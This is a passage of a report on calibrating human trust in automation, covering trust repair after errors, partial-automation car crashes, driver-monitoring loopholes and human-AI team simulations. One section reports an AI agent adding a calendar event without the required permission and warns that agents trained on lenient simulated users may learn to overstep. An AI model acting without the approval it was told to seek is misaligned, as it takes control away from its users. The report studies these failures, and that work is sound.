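1. **Make the situation safe.** If the fault could recur, the system should stop or hand over control while the person still has time to take it.
2. **Report the error**, even if nobody has noticed it.
3. **Estimate the chance of success again**, for this task and these conditions.
4. **Apply the four rules above** to decide whether to reduce autonomy, dampen trust, repair it or carry on.
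5. **Match the message to the cause**, as in the table below.
6. **Watch what the person does next.** If they reject good advice, they may need to see the system succeed on something low in risk. If they accept bad advice, the message reassured them too much.

| What the system knows | What it should tell the person |
|---|---|
| It was at fault, and the fault is fixed | What went wrong, what has changed and how the new version did in tests |
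| It was at fault, and the fault remains | What went wrong and when not to rely on it |
| It doesn't know the cause | That it failed, that it doesn't know why and what to check for now |
| Something else caused the error | The cause, with evidence that the person can check |
| It refused for a good reason | The reason, at the moment it refuses |

When the cause is unknown, a delivery robot might say that it left medicine in the wrong room, that it doesn't know why, and that someone should check the next few deliveries. It should not guess at the cause, because if it blames a dirty camera and then fails with a clean one, people have reason to doubt its explanations as well as its deliveries.

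The evidence conflicts on when a system should try to repair trust. Webb and Hunt report from a review that apologies work better soon after the error. But in Robinette and colleagues' simulated evacuation, more people followed the robot when it tried to repair trust during the emergency than when it had done so after its earlier mistake. A system can explain the error at once and briefly repeat the explanation when the person next has to decide whether to rely on it.

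A promise is worth making only when there is a fix behind it. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), an online study of repeated failures, found that a robot that made a promise and broke it lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. A calculation with invented numbers shows one reason. Suppose a robot fails 40 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if someone has fixed it, and that its promise leaves a person 60 per cent sure of a fix. They now expect it to fail 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19 per cent of the time. If it fails again, the chance that anyone fixed it drops to

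(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40) = 0.16

The person again expects the robot to fail 34 per cent of the time, and has little reason to believe its next promise, even if it is true. The failure that first seemed to be one of ability now looks like dishonesty, and trust lost that way is harder to repair. After a second failure of the same kind, the robot should stop doing the task alone until someone has found the fault and tested the fix.

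## Sharing control of a car

In a partly automated car, the driver and the car assess each other throughout the journey, and a mistake by either can kill someone within seconds. Ford's BlueCruise is a well-documented example because the NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which it was engaged. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible even on the mapped highways where it allows hands-free driving.

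### One drive through the loop

A drive might go like this, with the details of BlueCruise taken from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026):

1. The driver switches the system on. It engages only if the car is centred between visible lane markings and the driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel, so the car checks the driver before it starts to steer.
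2. The driver watches the road while a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes.
3. The car reaches a limit. Its software may detect this, as when the mapped highway ends, or the driver may have to notice it.
4. If the software has detected the limit, the car displays a takeover request.
5. The driver takes the wheel or brakes.
6. Both sides now have new evidence. The driver knows more about where the car needs help, and the car has a record of how quickly the driver responded.

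On 24 February 2024, a Ford driver in San Antonio, Texas, went through the last three steps twice within ten minutes. Each time the car left hands-free mode, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, and the driver did so within 2 seconds. More than five minutes later, the car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. The emergency braking system did not detect a hazard, and the driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen.

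Artificial trust applies to one task at a time. A car that judged this driver by his responses to takeover requests would have rated him highly, but spotting a hazard without being alerted is a different task.

Drivers also learn different things from the same events. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan and Ayoub (2023) gave drivers eight takeover requests in a simulator, with false alarms in one condition and missed warnings in another. They sorted the drivers into believers, oscillators and disbelievers, similar to the three types Guo and Yang found among drone operators. This resemblance is weaker evidence for three types than it looks, because they sorted the drivers with K-means, which produces as many groups as the researcher specifies.

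### How long a takeover takes

Estimates of takeover time vary widely. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) cites a simulator study that found about 7 seconds, others that found 2 to 3.5 seconds, and experiments in real cars in which drivers needed less than one second. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres a second. If its sensors detect a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, an immediate request to take over gives the driver 3.6 seconds before impact. That is more than enough time by some of these estimates, but only about half of the 7 seconds found in the first study.

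Part of the variation probably comes from what researchers count as a takeover. In Morales-Alvarez and colleagues' own experiment, 14 people rode in an automated Toyota on an empty test track and took over by touching the wheel or a pedal. A driver can do either by reflex, before knowing what is wrong.

Before each request to take over, participants did nothing, named the colours of words on a phone, typed a text backwards or felt for screws in a bag of chocolate balls. The type of task affected how quickly they took over. During the colour task, they looked up about every 4 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour and every 3 seconds at 50. But each request came after only 30 seconds of automation, so the experiment can't show how people respond after an uneventful hour.

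### Why a reliable car is hard to supervise

The crash rate depends on both the car and the driver:

crashes per mile = serious errors per mile × chance that the driver misses one

Suppose that drivers pay less attention as errors become rarer. With invented numbers, three cars might compare like this:

| Miles between serious errors | Chance that the driver misses one | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
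| 100 | 2% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3,333 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

The second car makes a tenth as many errors as the first but crashes more often, because its driver is 15 times as likely to miss an error. The third car is the safest, even though its driver has stopped watching altogether. Making a supervised car more reliable can therefore make it more dangerous, until it is reliable enough to drive safely without supervision.

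Some current cars may be in that middle range. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, guesses in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong. Driving 1,000 miles at an average of 40 miles an hour would mean watching for 25 hours to catch one error, but Bainbridge put the limit of sustained attention at little more than half an hour.

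*Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019) describes a simulator study that built up drivers' trust and then tested it. The adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, first handled a series of vehicles cutting in and changing lanes. Then a trailer ahead swerved to reveal a stopped vehicle, which the system could not handle, and five of the ten drivers in the analysis hit the stopped vehicle.

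Drivers who reported more trust during the emergency braked later (correlation 0.75). But trust and braking may both have depended on when a driver noticed the danger, since someone who saw the stopped vehicle early would have lowered their trust rating and braked sooner. The two most cautious drivers, who had seldom trusted the system completely, both avoided the crash.

The same thing happened on real roads in San Antonio and, eight days later, in Philadelphia, when a car ahead of a Ford swerved around a stationary vehicle. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, because at high speed its sensors are more likely to misidentify a sign or bridge as a car and make the Ford brake without cause. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. A driver who has watched the car stop for queues of traffic at 50 miles an hour has good evidence of how it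 brakes at that speed, but not at 70.

A driver might cover thousands of miles in ordinary traffic without encountering such a limit. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends measuring drivers' experience by both the distance they have driven and the range of situations they have met, including malfunctions and recoveries.

### How the car judges the driver

Driver monitoring is a form of artificial trust in which the car estimates whether the driver is ready to act. A torque sensor can detect the force of a hand on the steering wheel, and a camera can estimate where the driver is looking.

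Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Some drivers barely meet even the requirement to hold the wheel. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using a hands-on system received a warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average.

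A camera provides more direct evidence. BlueCruise warns the driver after 5 seconds of looking away, with a message and usually a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, it adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 miles an hour, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

Designers can add a lockout, which disables the automation for a while after repeated warnings. Both last resorts have drawbacks. A car crawling along a fast road is a hazard much like the stationary Honda, and a lockout gives full control to someone who has just shown that they aren't paying attention. Still, the prospect of either gives drivers a reason to respond to earlier warnings.

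The 5-second timer also had a large loophole, since a 0.2-second look at the road reset it. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
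|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warn after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Doesn't add them up | Detect 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counts as looking at the road | Detect it |

In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds and glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP's rule would have called for a warning at least 5 seconds before impact, unless a longer look at the road had reset its count of time spent looking away.

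An extra warning might not have saved anyone, though. The driver had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen after both. Adding up short glances would catch more distraction, but the car also has to keep the driver's attention on the road.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness, which is that the software can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. The Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone, killing their drivers. The camera data showed the Ford's driver looking ahead for the last 5 seconds, but a picture taken 2 seconds before impact showed part of a rectangular object in her hand near the top of the wheel. When investigators had someone in a similar car hold a phone there and look at it, the software classified the person as looking through the windscreen.

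A driver's gaze can show that they aren't ready to take over, but even a driver who really is watching the road may not be ready. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers saw a hazard coming but expected the car to deal with it. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, which BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, began rating partial automation in 2024. Its tests include holding a mock phone and hanging a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. The NTSB says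 that the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, though those systems may have the same weaknesses.

### Messages that follow trust and road conditions

Besides monitoring the driver's attention, a car can estimate whether the driver's trust suits the driving conditions. *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers’ Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) presents a system for Level 3 cars that encourages the driver to rely on the car when trust is too low for the conditions and warns the driver when trust is too high. The system needs a running estimate of trust, such as the one produced by the Kalman filter in the same team's *Real-Time Estimation of Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (2020).

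Azevedo-Sa and colleagues report that this system moved drivers' trust in the right direction, and that trust was miscalibrated for about 40 per cent less time on average. This is good evidence that messages can change trust while someone is driving, but weaker evidence that they prevent crashes, because a hazard could still arise while the driver trusts the car too much.

The method also depends on the car estimating its own capability accurately. Suppose glare reduces its real capability to 0.40 but the software still estimates 0.85. A driver who sees the glare and sensibly lowers their trust to 0.50 appears to trust the car too little, so the car encourages them to rely on it more.

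A display of the car's confidence has the same weakness. It might help drivers decide when to watch more closely, but only if it usually drops before a failure. Suppose drivers without a display catch half of all failures. A display then gives warning of 40 per cent of failures, and drivers catch nine in ten of those. If they remain as watchful as before, they catch

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%

But if they begin to relax whenever confidence is high, and catch only one in ten of the other failures, the total falls to

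0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

Drivers would then be worse off than with no display. With these figures, the display helps only if they still catch at least 23 per cent of the failures it misses. Designers should therefore test a confidence display on the failures it doesn't predict as well as those it does.

### Names, advertisements and expectations

Drivers form expectations before the car sends them any message. In the experiment described earlier, a trust-promoting introduction delayed takeovers by more than a second. Advertising can act as such an introduction for millions of people. Tesla sold its driver assistance as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) and later added "(Supervised)" after experts and regulators complained that the name was misleading.

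In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is the slogan "Drives for You" on Tesla's website, which has a smaller-print footnote about supervision. When a driver asked on X whether it was possible to text while using the system, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road. According to *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026), Tesla's formal position is that drivers must be fully attentive with their hands on the wheel.

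Many owners of partly automated cars expect too much of them. An IIHS study by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of such cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12 and 52 per cent were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported more non-driving activities at the wheel. The differences between manufacturers can't be attributed to marketing alone, because their systems and customers also differ.

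Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two-thirds of whom thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measures professional opinion and can't show that advertisements cause crashes.

### What crash investigations can show

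NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's system warns drivers when its cameras can't see well. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. In some, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

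In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. This stage can lead to a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes a separate investigation into more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using the system.

The July letter adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A silent alert interrupts people less, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is likely to miss it.

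These drivers may have trusted the car too much without being careless. Someone can watch a foggy road closely and still not know that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle in front. Such a driver needs a better estimate of the car's capability. The San Antonio driver needed that too, but also needed to watch the road.

Crashes with automation engaged can have quite different causes. In June 2026, a Tesla crossed a lawn in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB preliminarily found in July that he had engaged it but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The finding doesn't explain why he pressed it, but it also doesn't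 show that he was leaving the driving to the car.

Drivers can also rely on automation that isn't on. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was on. The car veered into oncoming traffic. A count of crashes with automation engaged would leave this one out, even though he was relying on the system.

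To blame a crash on over-trust, investigators need evidence that the driver left a task to the automation, that the automation couldn't do it, and that the driver did so because they expected it to cope. The four crashes compare as follows:

| Crash | Was the automation driving? | Sign of over-reliance | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Yes | Looked away for 4 of the last 5 seconds | Distraction by the navigation screen |
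| Philadelphia | Yes | Probably using a phone | Alcohol, possibly cannabis, and speeding |
| Katy | No, the driver had overridden it | None in the preliminary finding | Accelerator pressed fully, reason not established |
| Shanahan's crash | No, though he thought it was | Bent down to pick up a phone | Mistake about whether the system was on |

The San Antonio crash is the clearest official example of over-reliance, because investigators ruled out intoxication of the Ford's driver. But people also look at navigation screens when driving manually, so the evidence for blaming over-reliance comes partly from studies that the NTSB cites. In those studies, drivers looked away from the road for longer and did other things more often when partial automation was on.

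It is not yet possible to tell from official records how often over-reliance causes crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. Crash counts also need to be compared with miles driven, with and without automation, on similar roads. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode, which would provide some of this data.

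### Whether drivers should supervise at all

The best argument for having drivers supervise the automation is that attentive people catch things the sensors miss. In both Ford crashes, a driver just ahead saw the stationary vehicle and swerved around it, although the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. Automation can also catch human mistakes. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner quoted by Carscoops, has trouble seeing at night and believes her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian.

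McBride's example also shows the weakness of the argument, because a driver who can't see well at night benefits most from the automation but is least able to correct it in the dark. The NTSB concludes from decades of research that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. In all its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, it found that inattention or distraction caused by over-reliance was among the probable causes. A safety plan that depends on drivers monitoring the automation is hard to defend, especially when the automation itself makes them worse at it.

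Driverless taxis avoid the problem by giving the passenger nothing to supervise. Passengers still have to decide whether to get in, and could trust the taxi too much, but falling asleep on the way doesn't make a crash more likely. The taxi's operator and regulators are mainly responsible for judging its reliability, and they have far more evidence than any one driver. If a car made a serious error every 100,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would see one about once a decade, whereas a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year would record about 500 a year. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved new rules for automated cars without a supervising driver. But a Level 4 taxi works only within a limited area, so it can't replace supervised cars everywhere.

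Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, propose swapping the roles so that the person drives and the automation steps in when monitoring detects distraction. The driver stays in practice, and a failure of the automation matters only if it coincides with a lapse by the driver. But drivers who know they have a backup may allow themselves more lapses, as people supervising automation do now.

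Shared steering keeps the automation on but gives the driver something to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whom the NTSB cites, found that drivers stayed more engaged when the car kept its lane less precisely and yielded more easily to their steering. The car performs slightly worse on its own, which discourages drivers from leaving everything to it, but this works only if they keep their hands on the wheel.

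On this evidence, relying on the driver to supervise is easiest to justify when the driver is already steering, and hardest when the car allows hands-free driving at speeds where its cruise control won't slow for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB has recommended better monitoring, emergency braking that drivers can't switch off while BlueCruise is in use, and tighter control of speed, but it has not asked Ford to withdraw hands-free driving. Lower speed might have helped in Philadelphia even with an inattentive driver, since the NTSB found that at the 45-mile-an-hour limit the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

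## Using simulations to train and test human-AI teams

Nobody can stage a fatal crash to see how a driver's trust changes, so much of the evidence about trust comes from simulations. The word covers three arrangements, which support different conclusions:

| Arrangement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Real people work with an AI on a simulated task | How people respond to a failure that researchers have chosen | How they would respond with lives or jobs at stake |
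| A program plays the person, to test the AI | Whether the AI copes with the behaviour that designers programmed | Whether real people behave that way |
| A person and an AI practise together before real work | Whether they work together better after practice | Whether the benefit lasts, unless researchers follow them into the real work |

### How dependence on a partner affects trust

An AI that only gives advice is easy to ignore, but a partner holding the other end of a stretcher is not. Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, tested whether this kind of dependence changes how people adjust their trust. Eighty people each had ten minutes to rescue victims from a flooded area on a computer map, with the help of a virtual agent called RescueBot. The researchers put 20 people in each of four groups:

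- **Complete independence:** the person and RescueBot could each do every job alone.
- **Complementary independence:** only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the person could carry victims.
- **Optional interdependence:** either could work alone, but working together was four times as fast.
- **Required interdependence:** they had to do every job together.

Extreme rain fell three times, and anyone caught in the open lost 10 points out of a possible 36. RescueBot correctly advised taking shelter the first time. The second time it wrongly predicted light rain and told people to keep working, then apologised and explained its mistake. Its third warning was correct. People rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each rainfall:

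| Group | After first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation between trust and RescueBot's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell in every group after the wrong forecast and partly recovered after the next correct one. It was still significantly lower at the end than at the start only in the two groups that could work jointly. Trust in these groups also followed RescueBot's record more closely, which went from 100 per cent correct to 50 and then 67. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that working jointly helps people calibrate their trust more accurately.

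But the correlation measures whether trust rises and falls with the record, not whether it is at the right level. Someone whose ratings went from 5 to 1 to 2 would follow the record perfectly and still trust RescueBot far too little. If we crudely treat 1 on the scale as 0 per cent and 5 as 100, all four groups ended between 63 and 68 per cent, close to the true 67. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that joint work makes trust more responsive than that it makes trust more accurate.

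People's reliance on RescueBot did not follow their trust in it. The published averages imply that 73 per cent followed the first warning, 75 per cent followed the wrong advice and 85 per cent followed the last warning, when they trusted RescueBot less than at the start. The likely reason is that people lost so few points by sheltering. A perfect score works out at 3.6 points a minute, so 20 seconds in shelter meant losing about 1.2 points, compared with 10 for being caught in the rain. Sheltering was worthwhile if the chance of extreme rain was above 12 per cent, so even people who doubted the warning had good reason to follow it.

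RescueBot's mistake was a wrong weather forecast, which is little evidence of how well it could lift a victim. The questionnaire asked about RescueBot as a whole, so its answers can't show whether people lost trust only in its forecasts or in its lifting too.

### When one faulty drone lowers trust in the others

Researchers distinguish component-specific trust from system-wide trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other systems. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) studies system-wide trust.

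De Visser and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with four automated aids, each a drone whose software identified targets in pictures. Participants (apparently 161, based on the published statistics) could accept the software's answer or open the picture and check. For about half of them, all four drones were always right. For the rest, the first drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Only some people in each group could see how well each drone was performing.

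People without this information checked a lot of pictures, and their trust did not differ significantly whether or not they had a faulty drone. With the information, people with four perfect drones trusted them more and checked much less. Those with one faulty drone trusted it far less than the other three and checked it more often. They also answered more accurately than people who had a faulty drone but no information. But they trusted their three perfect drones less than people with four perfect drones trusted theirs, which fits the extra checking described earlier.

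Needless checks can take up a lot of time. Suppose four drones, one of them faulty, each send 50 pictures, and checking a picture takes 8 seconds. Checking every picture from the faulty drone takes just under 7 minutes. Checking 40 per cent of the pictures from the other three takes another 8 minutes and finds no mistakes.

Walliser and colleagues also tried training people with practice scenarios. De Visser and colleagues report that performance information and training together produced the best checking rates and response times, though they don't say how much the training added.

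System-wide trust was a mistake in this experiment because the researchers had made the other drones perfect. Real drones often run the same software, so a fault in one is some evidence about the rest. Suppose that 20 per cent of faults affect the whole fleet and make every drone right only 70 per cent of the time. When one drone starts to fail, there is a 20 per cent chance that any other drone is faulty too. If that other drone then gets ten pictures right in a row, the chance falls to

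(0.2 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.8 × 1) = 0.007

The operator is therefore right to be suspicious of the whole fleet, but only at first. A useful display would show each drone's record and whether all the drones share the faulty part.

Experience may help people tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots could do so, and that one unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others. This doesn't rule out such an effect in pilots, but it is a reason not to assume that they would react as other participants did.

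### Swapping roles with a robot

The drone operators learned about their drones, but the drones learned nothing about them. Cross-training, which human teams have long used, teaches both sides by having them swap jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it for a person who places screws and a robot that drills them. It works like this in a virtual workshop:

1. The robot starts with a plan and a guess about what the person will do.
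2. The person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts what the person does in each situation and updates its predictions.
3. They swap. The person drills in the order and at the moments they would like the robot to, while the robot places screws as it predicts the person would. The robot raises the value of each drilling action the person chose.
4. The robot works out a new plan from the updated predictions and values, and they repeat the process.

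The more weight the robot's initial estimate carries, the more slowly its predictions change. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the person will place the next screw while it drills, and this counts as four earlier observations, two in which the person did so and two in which they did not. If the person does so in all three training rounds, the estimate rises to (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 71 per cent. If the initial estimate counted as 40 observations, it would rise only to 53 per cent.

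Nikolaidis and Shah tested the method with 36 people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They deliberately started the robot with a plan that went against each person's stated preference. One group cross-trained. The other kept placing screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard learning algorithm used the ratings. Everyone then did the job with a real industrial robot:

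| | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Trust that the robot would do the right thing at the right time (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |

Among the 20 people who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled another, cross-training increased the time they and the robot were both moving by 71 per cent and cut waiting by 29 per cent. The paper reports the cut in waiting as 41 per cent, but that is how much longer the comparison group waited.

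These differences are large, but they may not come from swapping roles. Cross-trained people showed the robot what they wanted, while the others could only score what it did. The cross-training sessions were also slightly longer. A comparison group in which people demonstrated the drilling but the robot did not take over the placing would show whether the swap itself matters.

Cross-trained people probably had good reason to trust the robot more, since it did more of what they wanted. But the experiment didn't test whether they would notice if the robot became unreliable. Some people in the other group stood back while the robot was moving, which Nikolaidis and Shah suggest may be a sign of strain, though standing closer is better only if the robot is safe.

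In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) again report significant gains in teamwork and trust. Nikolaidis and Shah both co-wrote it, and there appears to be no independent replication.

Other kinds of training can raise trust without improving performance. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment in which teams of three people and an AI flew simulated missions. Some teams practised communicating and responding to automation failures. They communicated better and trusted more than other teams, but performed no better than teams that had practised only the basic skills.

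A cheaper method is to have a robot's developers explain its abilities to the people who will work with it, and to have everyone share what they have observed at set points during the job. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) reports that such briefings and debriefings led to better-calibrated trust in a European robot inspection project. This is the project's own account, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

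### Programs that play the person

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, whereas a program can play the human partner thousands of times overnight. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, used simulated people to compare five ways of including trust when a search and rescue team divides up its work. One ignored trust. The others were an older model with fixed levels of trust, OPTIMo, the Beta model and a new one based on expectations. In the new model, trust changes according to how far a robot's performance P differs from what people expected, E:

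new trust = old trust + α × tanh(β × (P − E))

The tanh function limits how much a single surprise can change trust. With α at 0.10 and β at 2, a robot that performs at 0.9 when people expected 0.6 would raise their trust from 0.70 to 0.75.

Each method ran 100 times with two people and two robots, five of each, and ten of each. All five methods completed between 33 and 35 per cent of tasks in the smallest teams and between 60 and 63 per cent in the middle-sized teams. In the largest teams, the new model and the Beta model did best, with 82 per cent. The new model was also the fastest in the largest teams, but by only 0.15 seconds. Obi and colleagues describe it as significantly faster, although completion times varied so much that chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.4 seconds.

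The paper concludes that trust matters more in larger teams. But the larger teams also worked on harder terrain, so the simulation can't show whether team size or terrain made the difference. The simulation may also have tested the Beta model incorrectly. The formula printed in the paper increases the count of bad experiences after a success instead of after a failure. If the program used this formula, it wasn't running the Beta model.

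Even a large difference would not have shown which model describes people best, because the simulated people had a walking speed, a range of vision and whatever level of trust the model calculated. A real supervisor might take a job away from a robot for reasons that none of the five models includes.

Language models can imitate people in more detail. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test AI agents that do useful work without being asked, such as preparing to rebook a flight. The test has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and three kinds of user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without approval. Fixed rules determine whether the user approves a request, and the language model writes the reply. That model and a second one then rate how much the user would trust the agent.

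The models' trust ratings mostly reflected the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70). Claude Opus 5 matched the user's wishes about how far to go only 52 per cent of the time, but the raters still gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence.

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to read accounts of an agent's week. In one account, the user tells the agent to always ask before adding study sessions to the calendar. On the fourth day, it adds one without asking, at a time when the user is free, and no harm results. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points out of 5 when an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. If the agent overstepped in the middle of the week and then behaved properly, trust ended at 3.43, a full point below where it began, even though participants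 considered its last action entirely appropriate.

This suggests that language models' trust ratings do not match people's when an agent does good work without permission. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the models seem to rate mainly ability, while people also care about integrity. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models and the people rated different accounts, and the people were reading about someone else's calendar. A better test would give both groups the same pairs of accounts, each pair differing only in whether the agent asked first, and compare how far each group's ratings fell.

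The mismatch between simulated and real users would do more harm in training than in testing. If a simulated user hardly objects when an agent oversteps, training with that user gives the agent little incentive to ask permission. Planners that track trust already exploit errors in their models of people, and an agent trained on simulated users could exploit errors in the simulation in the same way.

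### What changes outside the simulator

RescueBot's partners risked only losing points. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or leave them so busy that they accept whatever the AI suggests. Some realism may be unnecessary. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues surveyed 12 people with military backgrounds, who accepted tasks that only resemble military ones, provided that teams must make complex decisions from a lot of incoming information. But expert opinion about what a good simulation needs can't show that people will behave the same way in a simulation as they would in real danger.

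Short sessions can also give misleading results. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-teaming* that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first. A half-hour experiment may measure only that early optimism. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* for often examining one phase of teamwork in isolation and overlooking how teams adapt.

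Researchers usually schedule errors so that every participant sees one. One of RescueBot's three pieces of advice was wrong, about four minutes into the task. Real errors may be far rarer, and people, such as drivers of partly automated cars, are less ready for them. Because RescueBot announced its mistake, the experiment shows how people react to an error they know about, but not whether they would have noticed it.

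RescueBot's 80 human partners were mostly young, like the drivers in the trust-estimation studies. The researchers recruited them through university contacts, and 69 were aged 18 to 24. Younger people may be more comfortable with a game-like task, and they lack the experience that seems to have helped the fighter pilots.

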